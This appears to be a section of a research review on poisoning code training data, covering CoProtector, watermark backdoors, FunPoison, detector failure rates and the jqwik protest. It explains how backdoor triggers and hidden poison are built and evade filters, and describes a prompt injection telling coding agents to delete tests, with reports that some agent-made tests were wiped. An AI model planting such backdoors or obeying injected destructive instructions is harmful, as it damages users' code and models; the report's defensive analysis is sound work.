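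Bluffs also make things harder for a developer who ignores notices, because the developer can't tell which marked repositories are safe or rely on them as examples for training a poison detector. But bluffs weaken the threat as well, because they reduce the amount of poison in the marked repositories. If nearly every owner bluffed, training on all of those repositories would do the model little harm.

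None of this helps much against malicious poisoning, because someone who plants a backdoor wants developers to collect the file and has good reason to leave the notice off. A crawler that skips marked repositories would avoid announced sabotage but almost no other poisoning.

### Poison among 394,471 functions

To measure the damage, Sun and colleagues used 394,471 Java functions paired with comments from CodeSearchNet, a public dataset drawn from GitHub. They trained three models. DeepCS searches for code that matches a description, GPT-2 writes code from a description, and the third model summarises code. GPT-2 had already been pretrained on general text, while the other two were trained from scratch.

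CoProtector tested four kinds of untargeted poison: replacing names and values in the code with random words, mixing in statements from other functions, renaming variables and functions, and reversing the meaning of comments. The researchers added the poison to the clean data, so "10%" means one poisoned pair for every ten clean ones, or about 9% of the mixture, and "100%" means half of the mixture is clean.

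DeepCS had to find the right function among 1,000 candidates for each of 434 queries. Its score was the *mean reciprocal rank*:

MRR = (1/Q) Σ (1/rankᵢ)

Q is the number of queries and rankᵢ is the position of the right answer for query i. A right answer scores 1 in first place, 1/2 in second, and 1/10 in tenth.

DeepCS scored 0.378 after training on clean data. With 10% poison, random words did the most damage, lowering the score by 7.3%, to about 0.35. The other three kinds lowered it by 1.1% to 3.6%. At 100% poison, the paper lists falls of 13.9% to 37.8%, although its figures for that level are inconsistent. GPT-2 was most vulnerable to renaming, which at 100% reduced the overlap between its output and the original code by about 24%.

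These results fit the idea that general damage depends on the share of poison in the data. Adding 10% to the training version of The Stack v3 would take about 490 billion tokens, an enormous amount for volunteers to supply.

The experiment also didn't measure what a developer loses by skipping marked repositories, which contain working code as well as poison. Sun and colleagues used the same clean code in both conditions, so the 7.3% fall doesn't account for any benefit from the extra working code. Ignoring the notices could therefore reduce performance by less than 7.3%, or even improve it.

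### When filtering cost more than the poison

A developer could also collect the marked repositories and try to filter out the poison. Sun and colleagues tested this with activation clustering and spectral signatures, which look for samples with unusual internal representations in a trained model. Activation clustering did badly even on the clean dataset, where it discarded 194,065 of the 394,471 pairs (49.2%).

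The researchers then added random-word poison, filtered the data, and trained DeepCS on what was left. The table shows how far its search score fell compared with training on the original clean data:

| Poison added | No filtering | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 7.3% | 34.9% | 8.2% |
| 100% | 23.4% | 47.4% | 46.3% |

In all four cases, the model would have done better if the developer had left the poison in, probably because the filters removed so much good code and still missed some of the poison.

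The case against activation clustering is much stronger than that against spectral signatures, where the difference at 10% between 7.3% and 8.2% is small enough to be chance. But the results for activation clustering were erratic, with a fall of 30.2% when the researchers added 0.1% poison and only 4.8% when they added 1%, so the exact figure of 34.9% may not be reliable either.

In the paper's detection results, Sun and colleagues use "FPR" to mean the share of discarded samples that were clean, which is the false discovery rate, not the false positive rate. In their best result, with 50% watermarked samples added, spectral signatures found 94.5% of the watermarked samples, but 37% of the 295,853 samples discarded were clean. That is about 109,000 samples, or 28% of all the clean data, which is the actual false positive rate.

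Some of those errors were unavoidable because the method deliberately discards more samples than the defender expects to be poisoned. Even if it found every poisoned sample, a third of the discarded samples would be clean.

### A retest on a newer model

In *Train in Vain*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested CoProtector's four methods on DeepSeek-Coder, a code model with 1.3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 100,000 Java functions from CodeSearchNet, poisoning 1%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the data. The three methods that change code had a noticeable effect only at 100%. The fourth, which reverses comments, had no significant effect at any level.

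One reason may be that DeepSeek-Coder had already been trained to write code, whereas DeepCS was trained only on the poisoned dataset. Fine-tuning on clean code raised the share of test problems that DeepSeek-Coder solved from 31% to 38%, so the poison had to cancel that modest improvement before it did any net harm. The new test also required working programs rather than good search results. Xiao and colleagues were introducing a rival method, FunPoison, which gave them a reason to emphasise CoProtector's weaknesses. Neither team tested CoProtector in pretraining a large model.

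The retest also found that almost none of the code compiled after any of the three methods had changed it. A compile check like the one used for SwallowCode is simpler than backdoor detection and could remove most of this poison, but it would also remove ordinary files that depend on the rest of their project. It would miss the reversed comments, because the code beneath them is unchanged.

When GPT-4 rewrote the files, it removed the poison from 96% of the samples with renamed variables but from only 18% of those with statements from other functions. A pipeline that rewrites its training code might therefore remove some of CoProtector's sabotage but leave the rest.

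Xiao and colleagues agree that people who poison a dataset should say so. They recommend notices in README files, licences or dataset descriptions, and clean copies for authorised users. But they advise against using their method by default in collaborative open-source projects, which CoProtector was made for.

### Watermarks as harmless backdoors

The *watermark* in CoProtector is a backdoor planted to prove misuse. The owner adds two rare features, a trigger and a target, to some of the code. A model trained on enough of this altered code learns to produce the target when given the trigger. To check a suspected model, the owner sends it requests with and without the trigger and compares how often the target appears in each set. A statistical test then gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the trigger had no effect.

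The owner needs only the model's answers, not access to its internals. In tests by Sun and colleagues, 500 requests were always enough when the watermarked samples amounted to 0.1% or 1% of the clean data. With too many watermarked samples, some models produced the target without the trigger, which could spoil the test.

A malicious backdoor works the same way, but with a harmful target. Sun and colleagues required that their features contain no toxic text or malicious code. The watermark lowered the models' performance by an average of only 0.8% at the 10% level.

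Four of CoProtector's five authors later developed a less visible version, *CodeMark* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2023). The paper argues that a conspicuous mark is good enough for a single repository, because skipping the repository takes less work than cleaning it. Someone who has taken a whole valuable dataset has more reason to find and remove the marks. CodeMark therefore replaces ordinary expressions with less common equivalents, so the programs still work.

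The researchers asked 22 developers to pick out suspicious code from ten short samples. Even after learning how both methods worked, the developers flagged only 15.6% of CodeMark's samples, compared with 70.7% of CoProtector's and 10.9% of unmarked ones. Of two automatic detectors, activation clustering found 30% to 56% of the marked samples but discarded 26% to 49% of the dataset, and spectral signatures found at most 5%. The dataset's owner could still prove misuse after either detector had filtered the data.

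*DeCoMa* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a better way to remove these watermarks. A model learns a watermark because the watermark's two features appear together unusually often, so DeCoMa searches the dataset for such pairs and ignores those that are also unusually common in a sample of clean code. In 12 tests on watermarks from CoProtector and CodeMark, it found every marked sample.

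DeCoMa also wrongly flagged 32% to 43% of clean samples, and unlike the earlier figure, this is a false positive rate. Yet models trained on the remaining data performed almost as well as before, so heavy filtering does not always do more harm than the poison. These models were versions of CodeT5, which was already pretrained, so they may have needed the discarded code less than DeepCS did.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *DuCodeMark*, tried to make removing a watermark harder and more damaging. Their watermark uses variations in coding style. Of the four detectors they tried, only KillBadCode found more than 57% of the marks, and in some tests it flagged every sample. They also added poison that the marked samples counteract during training, so filtering out those samples lets the poison take effect.

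With no samples removed, the models performed about as well as ones trained on clean data. When the researchers deleted all the marked samples, a model's success rate on one uncommon kind of function fell from 32% to 4%. That test used only seven functions. Also, no detector had removed all the marked samples without flagging everything else too.

### Telling a mark from an attack

DeCoMa cannot distinguish a watermark from an attack. It also detected every poisoned sample from two published backdoor attacks, with false positive rates of 33% and 34%. Chen and colleagues tested a dead-code version of CoProtector's watermark, and two static analysis tools found it in all 100 samples. But a file flagged for dead code might contain unused code left by a programmer, an attacker's trigger or an owner's watermark.

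The watermarking papers also reverse the usual roles, calling someone who trains on a protected dataset without permission the "attacker" and the person who planted the backdoor the "defender." Because DeCoMa could help people hide such misuse, Xiao and colleagues recommend giving it only to vetted researchers, though they also announce the public release of its code. Restricting access would keep the tool from developers who want to find malicious backdoors.

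A detector could try to distinguish owners' watermarks from malicious poisoning by examining the target instead of the trigger. CodeScan, for example, looks for a named vulnerability in a model's output, so it should ignore a watermark that only produces an unusual but secure expression. But this would show only whether the behaviour is harmful, not whether an attacker or an owner planted it. A target with a subtle logic error might also look harmless, and some suspicious trigger-target pairs are coincidences in ordinary code. Owners could show which watermarks are theirs by revealing them, but that would make the watermarks easy to remove.

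Whether a developer should remove a harmless mark depends on whether they have permission to use the dataset. If they do, they have little to gain and could lose a third of the clean code by trying. A developer who has no licence and deletes only the marked samples is destroying evidence while continuing to use the rest.

Developers who find a suspicious pair would do better to trace where the files came from and check the licence. If they have no permission to use the files, or the target is harmful, they can drop the whole source without working out why someone planted the pair. This would also avoid setting off DuCodeMark's hidden poison, which depends on someone removing the marked samples and keeping the others.

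DuCodeMark makes it harder to argue that owners' marks deserve an exemption from filtering. A developer entitled to use the data might run a backdoor filter as a routine security check and accidentally activate the poison. The model's users, who had taken nothing from the owner, would then receive faulty code.

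## FunPoison and inserted code that changes nothing when run

Three of CoProtector's four methods produce code that rarely compiles, so it is useless to people as well as bad for models. Xiao and colleagues introduced an alternative, FunPoison, in the paper that retested CoProtector. It adds code fragments that run without changing a program's behaviour, so people can still use the program but models learn badly from it. FunPoison is still protest sabotage because it is meant to deter unlicensed training, but the altered programs give the right answers, unlike Poison Fountain's faulty files.

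The researchers also put the same fragments where they would never run, and the damage almost disappeared. This comparison is the most direct evidence on whether inert junk code harms a model.

### Lower scores from working code

Xiao and colleagues designed FunPoison for owners who publish code for people to use but haven't agreed to let anyone train on it. They judge it by whether fine-tuning on the poisoned code still improves a model.

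FunPoison's main experiment fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder on clean and poisoned versions of the 100,000 Java functions used in the CoProtector retest. Unit tests then checked the model's answers to 164 Java problems from HumanEval-X, a multilingual version of HumanEval.

Before fine-tuning, the model solved 0.31 of the problems (about 51) at the first attempt. Clean fine-tuning raised the score to 0.38 (about 62). With 10% of the functions poisoned, the score fell to 0.20 (about 33), so FunPoison left the model worse than it was before fine-tuning. Further tests at the same poisoning rate, with different numbers of fragments to draw on, gave scores between 0.15 and 0.20.

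The table compares this with another test, MBPP, and with two larger models. Each poisoned dataset had a 10% poisoning rate:

| Model | Test | Before fine-tuning | Clean data | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | HumanEval-X | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | MBPP | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| CodeLlama 7B | HumanEval-X | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| CodeLlama 7B Instruct | HumanEval-X | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

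The effect was weaker on the larger models. CodeLlama 7B Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, lost the benefit of fine-tuning but was no worse than before. The ordinary CodeLlama 7B had little to gain from fine-tuning, and clean data harmed it about as much as poisoned data in a test with slightly randomized output and five attempts per problem. It solved 49% of problems before fine-tuning, 41% after fine-tuning on clean data and 42% after fine-tuning on poisoned data.

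One small model, StarCoderBase (about a billion parameters), was more sensitive. A poisoning rate of 1% was enough to bring it back down to roughly its level before fine-tuning.

A developer who tests the model would notice a drop like this and could go back to the original. That suits the owner's aim of making the data not worth taking. It also limits the harm to users, who would suffer only if the developer released the worse model anyway.

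Xiao and colleagues compared clean and poisoned versions of 984 Java programs, made by copying the 164 HumanEval-X solutions six times. The poisoned versions all compiled and behaved like the clean ones, and ran only slightly slower. The researchers also altered 191 of the 1,908 functions in Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library. The altered library passed all 57,764 of its unit tests.

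Unit tests, which could expose Poison Fountain's swapped branches, have nothing to find in FunPoison's code, because it is correct.

### The same fragments in code that never runs

A branch is a block of code that runs only if a condition is true. For their comparison, Xiao and colleagues put fragments from the same pool into branches whose condition is always false. The table shows how DeepSeek-Coder then did on HumanEval-X:

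| Fine-tuning data | Poisoning rate | Solved at first attempt |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 0.31 |
| Clean | 0% | 0.38 |
| FunPoison | 10% | 0.20 |
| Never-run branches | 1% | 0.37 |
| Never-run branches | 10% | 0.38 |
| Never-run branches | 50% | 0.34 |
| Never-run branches | 100% | 0.35 |

At a 10% rate, the fragments that never run did not change the score. Even at the two highest rates, the model scored higher than it had before fine-tuning. The drop from 0.38 to 0.34 is a difference of six or seven problems, which could easily be chance.

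Xiao and colleagues conclude that FunPoison works because its fragments lie on the program's execution path, and that exposure to the same text isn't enough. The comparison is good evidence for the second claim. The version whose fragments never run used the same model, original functions and pool of fragments, so it should have lowered the score too if junk text harmed a model wherever it appeared.

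Running may not be what matters. Fine-tuning does not run the code, and the model learns to predict the fragments' tokens in both versions, so whether a fragment would run can affect the model only through some difference in the text.

The false condition is one such difference. It always comes just before the junk, so the model can learn that junk follows only an impossible condition. The condition separates junk from normal code, as a backdoor's rare trigger would, and this protects the model's normal behaviour. FunPoison's fragments have no such marker, so the model learns to continue ordinary code with them.

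Experiments on web text support this explanation. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) pretrained models from scratch with junk added to the data. Adding documents whose words had been shuffled made a 15-million-parameter model worse. But with enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with the shuffled documents than without them, even when there was twice as much shuffled text as ordinary text. They suggest that larger models can distinguish the two kinds of text and still learn something from the shuffled kind.

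The advantage disappeared when they measured only how well the model predicted the first token of a document, before any context shows whether the words are shuffled. Mohri and colleagues expect junk to do harm when an ordinary context is followed by a wrong continuation, as in a sentence that names the wrong capital of France. FunPoison seems to fit that description better than the never-run fragments. But these experiments measured how well models predicted text, not whether they wrote working programs.

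Alternatively, the model may have learned to write useless code that never runs, without the test detecting it. HumanEval-X checks only whether a program gives the right results, so an answer with useless lines behind an impossible condition would still pass as long as it compiled. The score of 0.38 therefore shows that the model's programs were as correct as before, but they could have been longer and harder to read.

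Deciding between these explanations would require counting the junk in that model's answers or testing the effect of the false condition separately from the effect of running the code, and Xiao and colleagues report neither.

### Traces of the fragments in failed answers

The researchers searched the answers of models trained on FunPoison data for two kinds of trace and found that answers containing either one usually failed. At a 10% poisoning rate, one kind appeared in 435 of 820 answers, and 415 of those failed. The other appeared in 785 answers, and 755 of those failed.

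FunPoison checks that the code it adds is safe in the functions it alters, but a model that imitates this code does not. This could explain how harmless fragments lead to faulty programs. The model's versions might not compile, or might cause errors in the rest of its answer. The published counts do not show how often each happened.

The counts are also hard to interpret. At a poisoning rate of only 1%, the more common trace appeared in 520 of 820 answers, which suggests the search was also picking up ordinary code. Xiao and colleagues do not give a count for a model trained on clean data, which would have shown how often that happens.

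The figures for the 10% rate don't match the main result either. If 785 of the 820 answers contained the trace and 755 of those failed, at most 65 answers (8%) could have passed, far below the reported score of 0.20. This may be because some answers count more than once, but the paper doesn't say so. The researchers acknowledge that the link between traces and failures doesn't prove causation, so they added the never-run comparison.

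### Other kinds of dead code

The comparison with code that never runs covers only some dead code. The leftover line in the late-books function runs every time, but its result goes unused. It resembles a FunPoison fragment in that no false condition marks it as junk, but a programmer wrote it for that function, and it uses an existing variable. The experiment does not show whether many such leftovers would harm a model.

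The comparison also does not show that never-run code is safe in every respect. Tsai and colleagues note that attackers can use dead code as a backdoor trigger, and a score of 0.38 could not rule out a backdoor.

### Detectors that removed more good code than poison

Xiao and colleagues tried four detectors on the poisoned training data. The table gives the results at a 10% poisoning rate, with false discovery rates calculated from the other figures:

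| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | False discovery rate | Poisoned share after removal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spectral signatures | 17% | 6% | 76% | 8.9% |
| Activation clustering | 72% | 42% | 84% | 5.1% |
| KillBadCode | 41% | 24% | 84% | 7.9% |
| DeCoMa | 54% | 43% | 88% | 8.2% |

Three of the four detectors did little better than deleting functions at random, which would have left the poisoned share at 10%. DeCoMa, a tool designed to remove watermarks, would have deleted about 38,700 clean functions to remove 5,400 poisoned ones.

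KillBadCode did much better in earlier tests on backdoors, but it looks for recurring trigger tokens, and FunPoison has no single trigger. Its results would be even less useful if poison were rarer. At a 1% poisoning rate, its recall was 38% and its false positive rate was still 24%, so about 98% of flagged functions would have been clean.

Activation clustering did best at 10%, but its results were erratic. When half the functions were poisoned, it found only 15% of them and wrongly flagged 65% of the clean ones. Removing the functions it flagged raised the poisoned share of the data from 50% to 70.8%.

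The researchers then fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder on the data left by KillBadCode and DeCoMa. At the 10% rate, the models still did worse than before fine-tuning. The remaining poison is a likelier cause than the loss of clean functions, which would reduce the benefit of training but would not normally make a model worse than it was before.

Static analysis did not distinguish the poisoned programs from the clean ones. Xiao and colleagues ran 33 rules from CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known kinds of mistake, on the clean and poisoned versions of the 984 test programs. These included all of CodeQL's Java rules on redundant and dead code. Only one rule produced any alerts, and it flagged 4.3% of the programs in both versions. Standardising the layout of the training data with a formatting tool did not remove the poison's effect.

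They also trained a classifier, based on the older model CodeBERT, to recognise FunPoison's output. It flagged every clean function. Its reported accuracy was 10.39%, which would make sense if only about a tenth of the test functions were poisoned. If half were poisoned, as in the training data, flagging everything would give an accuracy of 50%.

Whatever the explanation, one failed classifier is weak evidence that FunPoison is hard to detect. CodeBERT can help with the related task of removing dead code. *DCE-LLM* (2025) describes a system for Java and Python programs in which a version of CodeBERT first picks out suspicious code. Xiao and colleagues say their results do not mean FunPoison is undetectable. They acknowledge that a developer might write rules specifically to find it, but they report no test of such rules.

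It's also unknown how many poisoned files would get through an ordinary curation pipeline. Zhang and colleagues did not include FunPoison among the published attacks they ran through their filters. Since the poisoned code compiles and works, filters that check only its form would probably keep most of it.

### Rewriting with older and newer models

A pipeline could also ask a language model to rewrite each file. When Xiao and colleagues tried this on 500 poisoned functions, GPT-4 cleaned 6% of them and CodeLlama 7B Instruct cleaned 7%. By contrast, GPT-4 had undone nearly all of CoProtector's variable renaming. A model meant to preserve what a program does may keep code that runs, even if it looks pointless.

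Developers now rewrite training code with newer models. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an Nvidia model, Nvidia rewrote all its raw Python code with Qwen3 32B, using instructions from SwallowCode and its own. It then checked the results for syntax errors and used a linter to check whether quality had improved. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) extends quality scoring and rewriting to 15 programming languages.

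None of these projects tested its rewriting on FunPoison. A capable model following the SwallowCode instructions to make programs more efficient might drop the useless steps, or it might keep them and give them better names.

Training a model to remove inserted code may work better than using a general one. *NatGen* (2022) describes a small model that learned to restore functions after its developers had made several kinds of alteration to them. It removed inserted code that never runs with 99% accuracy, compared with 40% for restoring renamed variables. However, the model had been trained on the same kinds of alteration, and the inserted blocks sat behind conditions that could never be true. FunPoison's fragments have no such marker, so they may be harder to remove.

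### Java, small models and fine-tuning

FunPoison's results cover only Java, and other languages would need their own versions of the method. Only 80.3% of the CodeSearchNet functions could be altered safely, so a nominal poisoning rate of 100% meant poisoning about 80% of them.

The models date from 2023 and 2024 and have 1 to 7 billion parameters. A stronger model would probably gain less from 100,000 ordinary functions, so the poison would have less improvement to cancel. Fujii and colleagues avoided near-frontier models in their own experiments because additional data improves them only slightly.

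The biggest gap is that Xiao and colleagues tested FunPoison only in fine-tuning. They say its effects on large-scale pretraining from scratch and on reinforcement learning remain an open question. In their experiments, the model was tested right after training on the poisoned functions. A model that saw those functions during pretraining would go through further training on other data, which might weaken any habit it learned from them. Reinforcement learning that rewards programs for passing tests could discourage the habit directly.

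An owner would also find it much harder to reach the same poisoning rate in a corpus like The Stack v3. They can alter 10% of a dataset they control, but they would control only a tiny part of the corpus, and everyone else's clean code would counteract the poison.

Larger models' tolerance of junk may not help much against FunPoison. Mohri and colleagues observed that tolerance with text that a model could learn to recognise as junk, whereas FunPoison's fragments blend into working code. There is no evidence yet on whether FunPoison in pretraining data would harm a model.

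### Disclosure and copied code

Xiao and colleagues call FunPoison "defensive" only when it deters unauthorised training, and warn that it could disrupt legitimate training. They want owners to provide notices, clean copies for authorised users, and a way to verify where a release came from.

The FunPoison paper advises against using its method by default in datasets intended for unrestricted training or in collaborative open-source projects. In a shared project, contributors would have to read and maintain the useless fragments along with the real code. Using the method in a project that welcomes AI training would also harm developers who had done nothing wrong.

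Programmers also have more reason to copy FunPoison's code into other projects than CoProtector's, because FunPoison's code works. If they copy it without the notice, a developer with permission to train on those projects could collect the fragments without warning.

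## What each defence misses and what it wrongly removes

No one has run every defence against every kind of poisoned code, so a comparison has to combine separate experiments. The table does this for the three protest tools, completion backdoors (which make a model suggest insecure code on cue) and ordinary bad code. "Measured" means an experiment tested the defence on that kind of code or something close to it. "Inferred" means the result follows from how the defence works. "Untested" means the studies discussed so far don't cover the combination, though others may.

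| Defence | Poison Fountain's code | CoProtector | FunPoison | Completion backdoors | Ordinary bad code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Measured: little effect | Untested | Untested | Measured: little effect | Inferred: removes copies, good or bad |
| Rule-based filters | Measured: little effect | Untested | Inferred: little effect | Measured: little effect | Measured: miss some broken files |
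| Quality classifiers | Untested on code | Untested | Untested | Untested on code | Measured: mixed benefit |
| Static analysis | Measured: little effect | Measured: most poison does not compile | Measured: no effect | Measured: catches visibly insecure code | Measured: small benefit |
| Backdoor detectors | Inferred: little effect | Measured: heavy loss of clean code | Measured: weak | Measured on related attacks: mixed | Inferred: little effect |
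| Rewriting | Untested | Measured: depends on the method | Measured: little effect | Untested | Measured: better models |
| Running tests | Inferred: catches some | Measured: most poison does not run | Measured: no effect | Inferred: little effect | Inferred: catches some |
| Notices and provenance | Measured: finds the main source | Inferred: works if crawlers check | Inferred: works if crawlers check | Inferred: no notice to find | Inferred: no notice to find |
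| Scanning the trained model | Inferred: no effect | Inferred: no effect | Inferred: no effect | Measured: works for named vulnerabilities | Inferred: misses most errors |

The experiments used different models, programming languages and amounts of poison, so the table can't be used to rank the defences, but no defence in it works on every kind of poison. Most of CoProtector's poison doesn't compile, so a compile check removes it, but nearly all of Poison Fountain's files have valid syntax and all of FunPoison's test programs compiled. Unit tests could expose Poison Fountain's broken logic, but FunPoison's programs pass them, and so would many programs with a security hole. CodeScan tests a finished model for a named vulnerability, so it doesn't apply when the poison is general junk.

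How well deduplication works depends on how much a poisoner repeats documents. Of the 2,000 responses that Zhang and colleagues collected from Poison Fountain, 98% were unique, and the 14 responses in Common Crawl were all different. By contrast, 179 pages from a blogger's tarpit in the same archive contained only 55 different documents, one of which appeared at 13 addresses.

Most of Poison Fountain's faults also contain nothing that static checks can detect. Zhang and colleagues give one example of each of the four types of defect, and three passed every filter they tried. The fourth used a type name that doesn't exist, which a program could catch by looking it up. But such lookups flag genuine code about as often as they flag poisoned code.

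How well rewriting works depends on both the poison and the model doing the rewriting. Xiao and colleagues found that GPT-4 cleaned 68% of the CoProtector samples that contained random words, while CodeLlama cleaned only 25%. Each model repaired half of the reversed comments. Neither cleaned more than 7% of FunPoison's samples.

The defences also differ in how much good code they remove. The reproduced StarCoder2 pipeline dropped 5% of ordinary GitHub files, whereas activation clustering discarded almost half of a clean dataset. Skipping every repository with a CoProtector notice would remove all the working code in them, including the code in bluff repositories, which contain no poison. Keeping only files that pass unit tests would probably remove the most good code, because many repository files can't run without the rest of their project.

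### The untested combinations

Nine of the 45 combinations are untested, and four of those involve quality classifiers. None of the studies ran a classifier designed for source code on any of the four kinds of poison. CoProtector's random words would probably score badly for readability, and FunPoison's pointless lines might too. The score for Poison Fountain's code is harder to predict because the code looks tidy, and a text classifier rated the service's fake documentation above real web pages.

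Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They asked six language models to find defects in Poison Fountain's output. The models' agreement with the human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. If a large model often misses the faults, a quality classifier trained on its scores will probably miss them too.

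Rewriting has not been tested on either Poison Fountain or completion backdoors. A rewriting model might correct two swapped branches, or it might keep the mistake and improve the names around it. Rewriting backdoored code might break or preserve the link between the trigger and the insecure code. Researchers could test this by counting the faults in a sample before and after rewriting, and by training a model on the rewritten files.

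Deduplication could remove a clean copy of code and keep one poisoned by FunPoison. Xiao and colleagues recommend giving authorised users a clean copy. If both copies became public and were similar enough to count as near-duplicates, a pipeline like StarCoder2's would keep the one from the more popular repository, whether or not it was clean.

Some of these gaps will be hard to fill. As a sensible precaution, Zhang and colleagues did not release the poison they collected, so other researchers can't test a new defence on the same files. They could collect fresh output, but the generator changes so often that a different result might come from the new poison rather than the new defence.

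### A million files with 1,000 poisoned

In the FunPoison experiment with 10% of functions poisoned, the backdoor detector KillBadCode found 41% of the poisoned functions. After it filtered the data, 7.9% of the remaining functions were poisoned, which means it had also removed about 24% of the clean functions.

If 100 of 1,000 functions are poisoned, KillBadCode misses 59 of the 100. If those 59 are 7.9% of the functions that remain, about 747 remain, and 688 of them are clean. The detector therefore removed 212 of the 900 clean functions, or about 24%. The false positive rate given in the paper's appendix is also 0.24.

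Now suppose that a corpus has one million files, that 1,000 are poisoned, and that both rates carry over:

- poisoned files caught: 0.41 × 1,000 = 410
- clean files discarded: 0.24 × 999,000 ≈ 240,000

The unrounded estimate of 23.6% gives about 236,000 clean files instead. Either way, about 99.8% of the flagged files would be clean. Deleting the same number of files at random would catch about 240 poisoned ones, only 170 fewer than the detector. Removing the flagged files would lower the poisoned share of the corpus from 0.1% to 0.078%. For even half of the flagged files to be poisoned at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.04%, or one clean file in 2,400.

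The rates may not carry over. They come from short Java functions, and Xiao and colleagues did not test datasets with less than 1% poison. KillBadCode chooses suspicious tokens by adding up scores across the whole dataset, so it would choose different ones in a larger corpus with many languages. However, its results were almost the same at 1% poison as at 10%.

KillBadCode flags about the same share of functions however much poison there is, which may mean it is reacting to tokens that are common in ordinary Java. FunPoison adds lines to a function, which would make the function more likely to contain one of those tokens by chance. This would explain why recall is higher than the false positive rate even if the detector hasn't recognised the poison.

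Two other detectors did no better than chance at the 1% rate. Spectral signatures flagged 7% of the clean functions and 6% of the poisoned ones, and activation clustering flagged 14% and 13%. DeCoMa did slightly better than chance, flagging 42% of the clean functions and 49% of the poisoned ones.

KillBadCode works much better on the threat it was designed for, backdoors with a repeated trigger. In earlier tests, it found all the poison, with an average false positive rate of about 6.8%. At those rates, it would catch all 1,000 poisoned files in the same million but also discard about 68,000 clean ones, so more than 98% of its flags would still be wrong.

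A very large corpus might be able to spare 68,000 or even 240,000 files, but the losses would be uneven because KillBadCode removes every file that contains one of its suspicious tokens. If the name of a little-used library were among those tokens, the developer could lose nearly every example of how to use it.

### Signals of intent

A developer could also consider who published a file and why, without needing to find a fault in it. The most direct evidence is a notice from the owner, such as the one CoProtector adds to a repository. Xiao and colleagues suggest signed lists of files or dataset hashes (short codes that change if the data changes), so developers can check where a release came from. These would show that a file is the one its owner published, but not whether the owner is honest.

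Notices can be false, as CoProtector's bluff repositories show. A missing notice means little, because attackers have no reason to add one and most ordinary projects don't need one.

Public claims can help locate poison. Reddit posts led Zhang and colleagues to all three sites whose output they counted in Common Crawl, but also to one for which the archive held only ordinary blog pages. A developer who blocked every site named in such posts could therefore have lost genuine writing. However, two sites that nobody had disclosed on Reddit supplied 88.5% of the output from these tools that the researchers found in the archive, though that output came from a tarpit and was not faulty code.

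If developers dropped projects based on claims of poisoning, someone could also get a rival's good code removed by making a false claim.

An account's history of angry posts may be a weak signal of sabotage. Among 175,246 Reddit accounts, Zhang and colleagues found that 27.4% of those that had posted about an action against AI had also posted something toxic, compared with 11.4% of all accounts. Most of the difference arose because people who post more have more chances to do both. After the researchers adjusted for the number of posts and each person's main community, accounts that discussed actions had about 31% lower odds of posting toxic content. Many of their posts exchanged information about tools.

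These were Reddit accounts, and most of their owners had only discussed a tactic, so the result may not apply to people who upload poisoned code. GitHub accounts provide other evidence, such as account age and earlier projects, but none of these studies tested whether it distinguishes saboteurs from ordinary programmers.

Coordinated uploads could reveal a campaign even when no single file looks suspicious. For example, Slopinator's automated uploads to GitHub might leave a pattern in the repositories' timing or structure, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

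Coordination is also weak evidence of motive. The fraudsters in the cryptocurrency case spread their documentation across several sites, much as a protest group might. Companies and universities publish many similar repositories too, for example when a whole class completes the same exercise.

People can also misstate their motives. Fortune (2025) describes a breach in which an intruder tampered with Amazon's AI coding assistant, Amazon Q, reportedly to expose the company's "security theater" rather than to carry out an attack. That may be true, but someone whose attack had failed could say the same. Amazon said it had stopped the attempt and that no customer resources were affected.

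### The jqwik protest

An incident involving jqwik, Johannes Link's open-source library for testing Java programs, suggests that protest can harm people other than AI companies. Version 1.10.0, released on 25 May 2026, printed an instruction telling AI coding agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. According to *protestware for coding agents* (2026), the instruction disappeared from view on an interactive terminal but remained in logs and in the output that an agent reads.

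This was a prompt injection, which is text written so that an AI system reading it during a task will mistake it for an instruction. Like the hidden instructions in the Claude Code demonstration, it targeted agents while they worked, not model training, so it was not data poisoning.

Link had argued on his blog in November 2025 that generative AI is unethical, and he described the instruction as "openly communicated resistance". The resistance was only partly open. The release notes strongly discouraged using the new version with coding agents, but a user discovered the instruction itself two days after the release. Link had not disguised it in the source code, where anyone could have read it. The user guide later said the line was hidden from terminals to spare human readers.

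It is unclear whether any agent obeyed the instruction. Slashdot's *Fed Up With Vibe Coders, Dev Sneaks Data-Nuking Prompt Injection*, which summarises reports from Ars Technica and Gizmodo, says that Claude Code flagged the instruction and did not follow it. The Executive Brief's *Jqwik’s May 25 stdout order wiped bot-made tests* asserts that tests were deleted and lists complaints to the project. One complaint's title implies that months of work were lost, but a title is weak evidence of that.

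OSnews defended Link, calling the instruction relatively benign and blaming programmers who let an AI tool add other people's code without checking it. One reader compared the deletion to repossession, since it affected only the use of Link's own library. Link said he meant to remove only content that bots had inserted.

The instruction made no such distinction. A team could have written hundreds of jqwik tests by hand before it started using an agent. If the agent had obeyed, the programmers would have borne the loss, not the company that made the agent. The user who reported the problem objected to both the destructive instruction and its concealment, and stopped using jqwik.

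Earlier protests in software packages also varied in the harm they did, so the label "protest" gives little indication of the damage to expect. *protestware for coding agents* reports that in January 2022, the packages colors and faker were overwritten with infinite loops. Two months later, node-ipc began overwriting files on computers with Russian or Belarusian internet addresses. That spring, other packages only displayed anti-war messages.

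The usual checks would not have identified jqwik 1.10.0 as a threat. Security scanners look for behaviour such as unexpected network connections or changes to files, and this release only printed text. Provenance checks would also have found nothing wrong, because the real maintainer had released it through the normal process. Link's blog post made his views public, but many programmers share those views and never sabotage anything.

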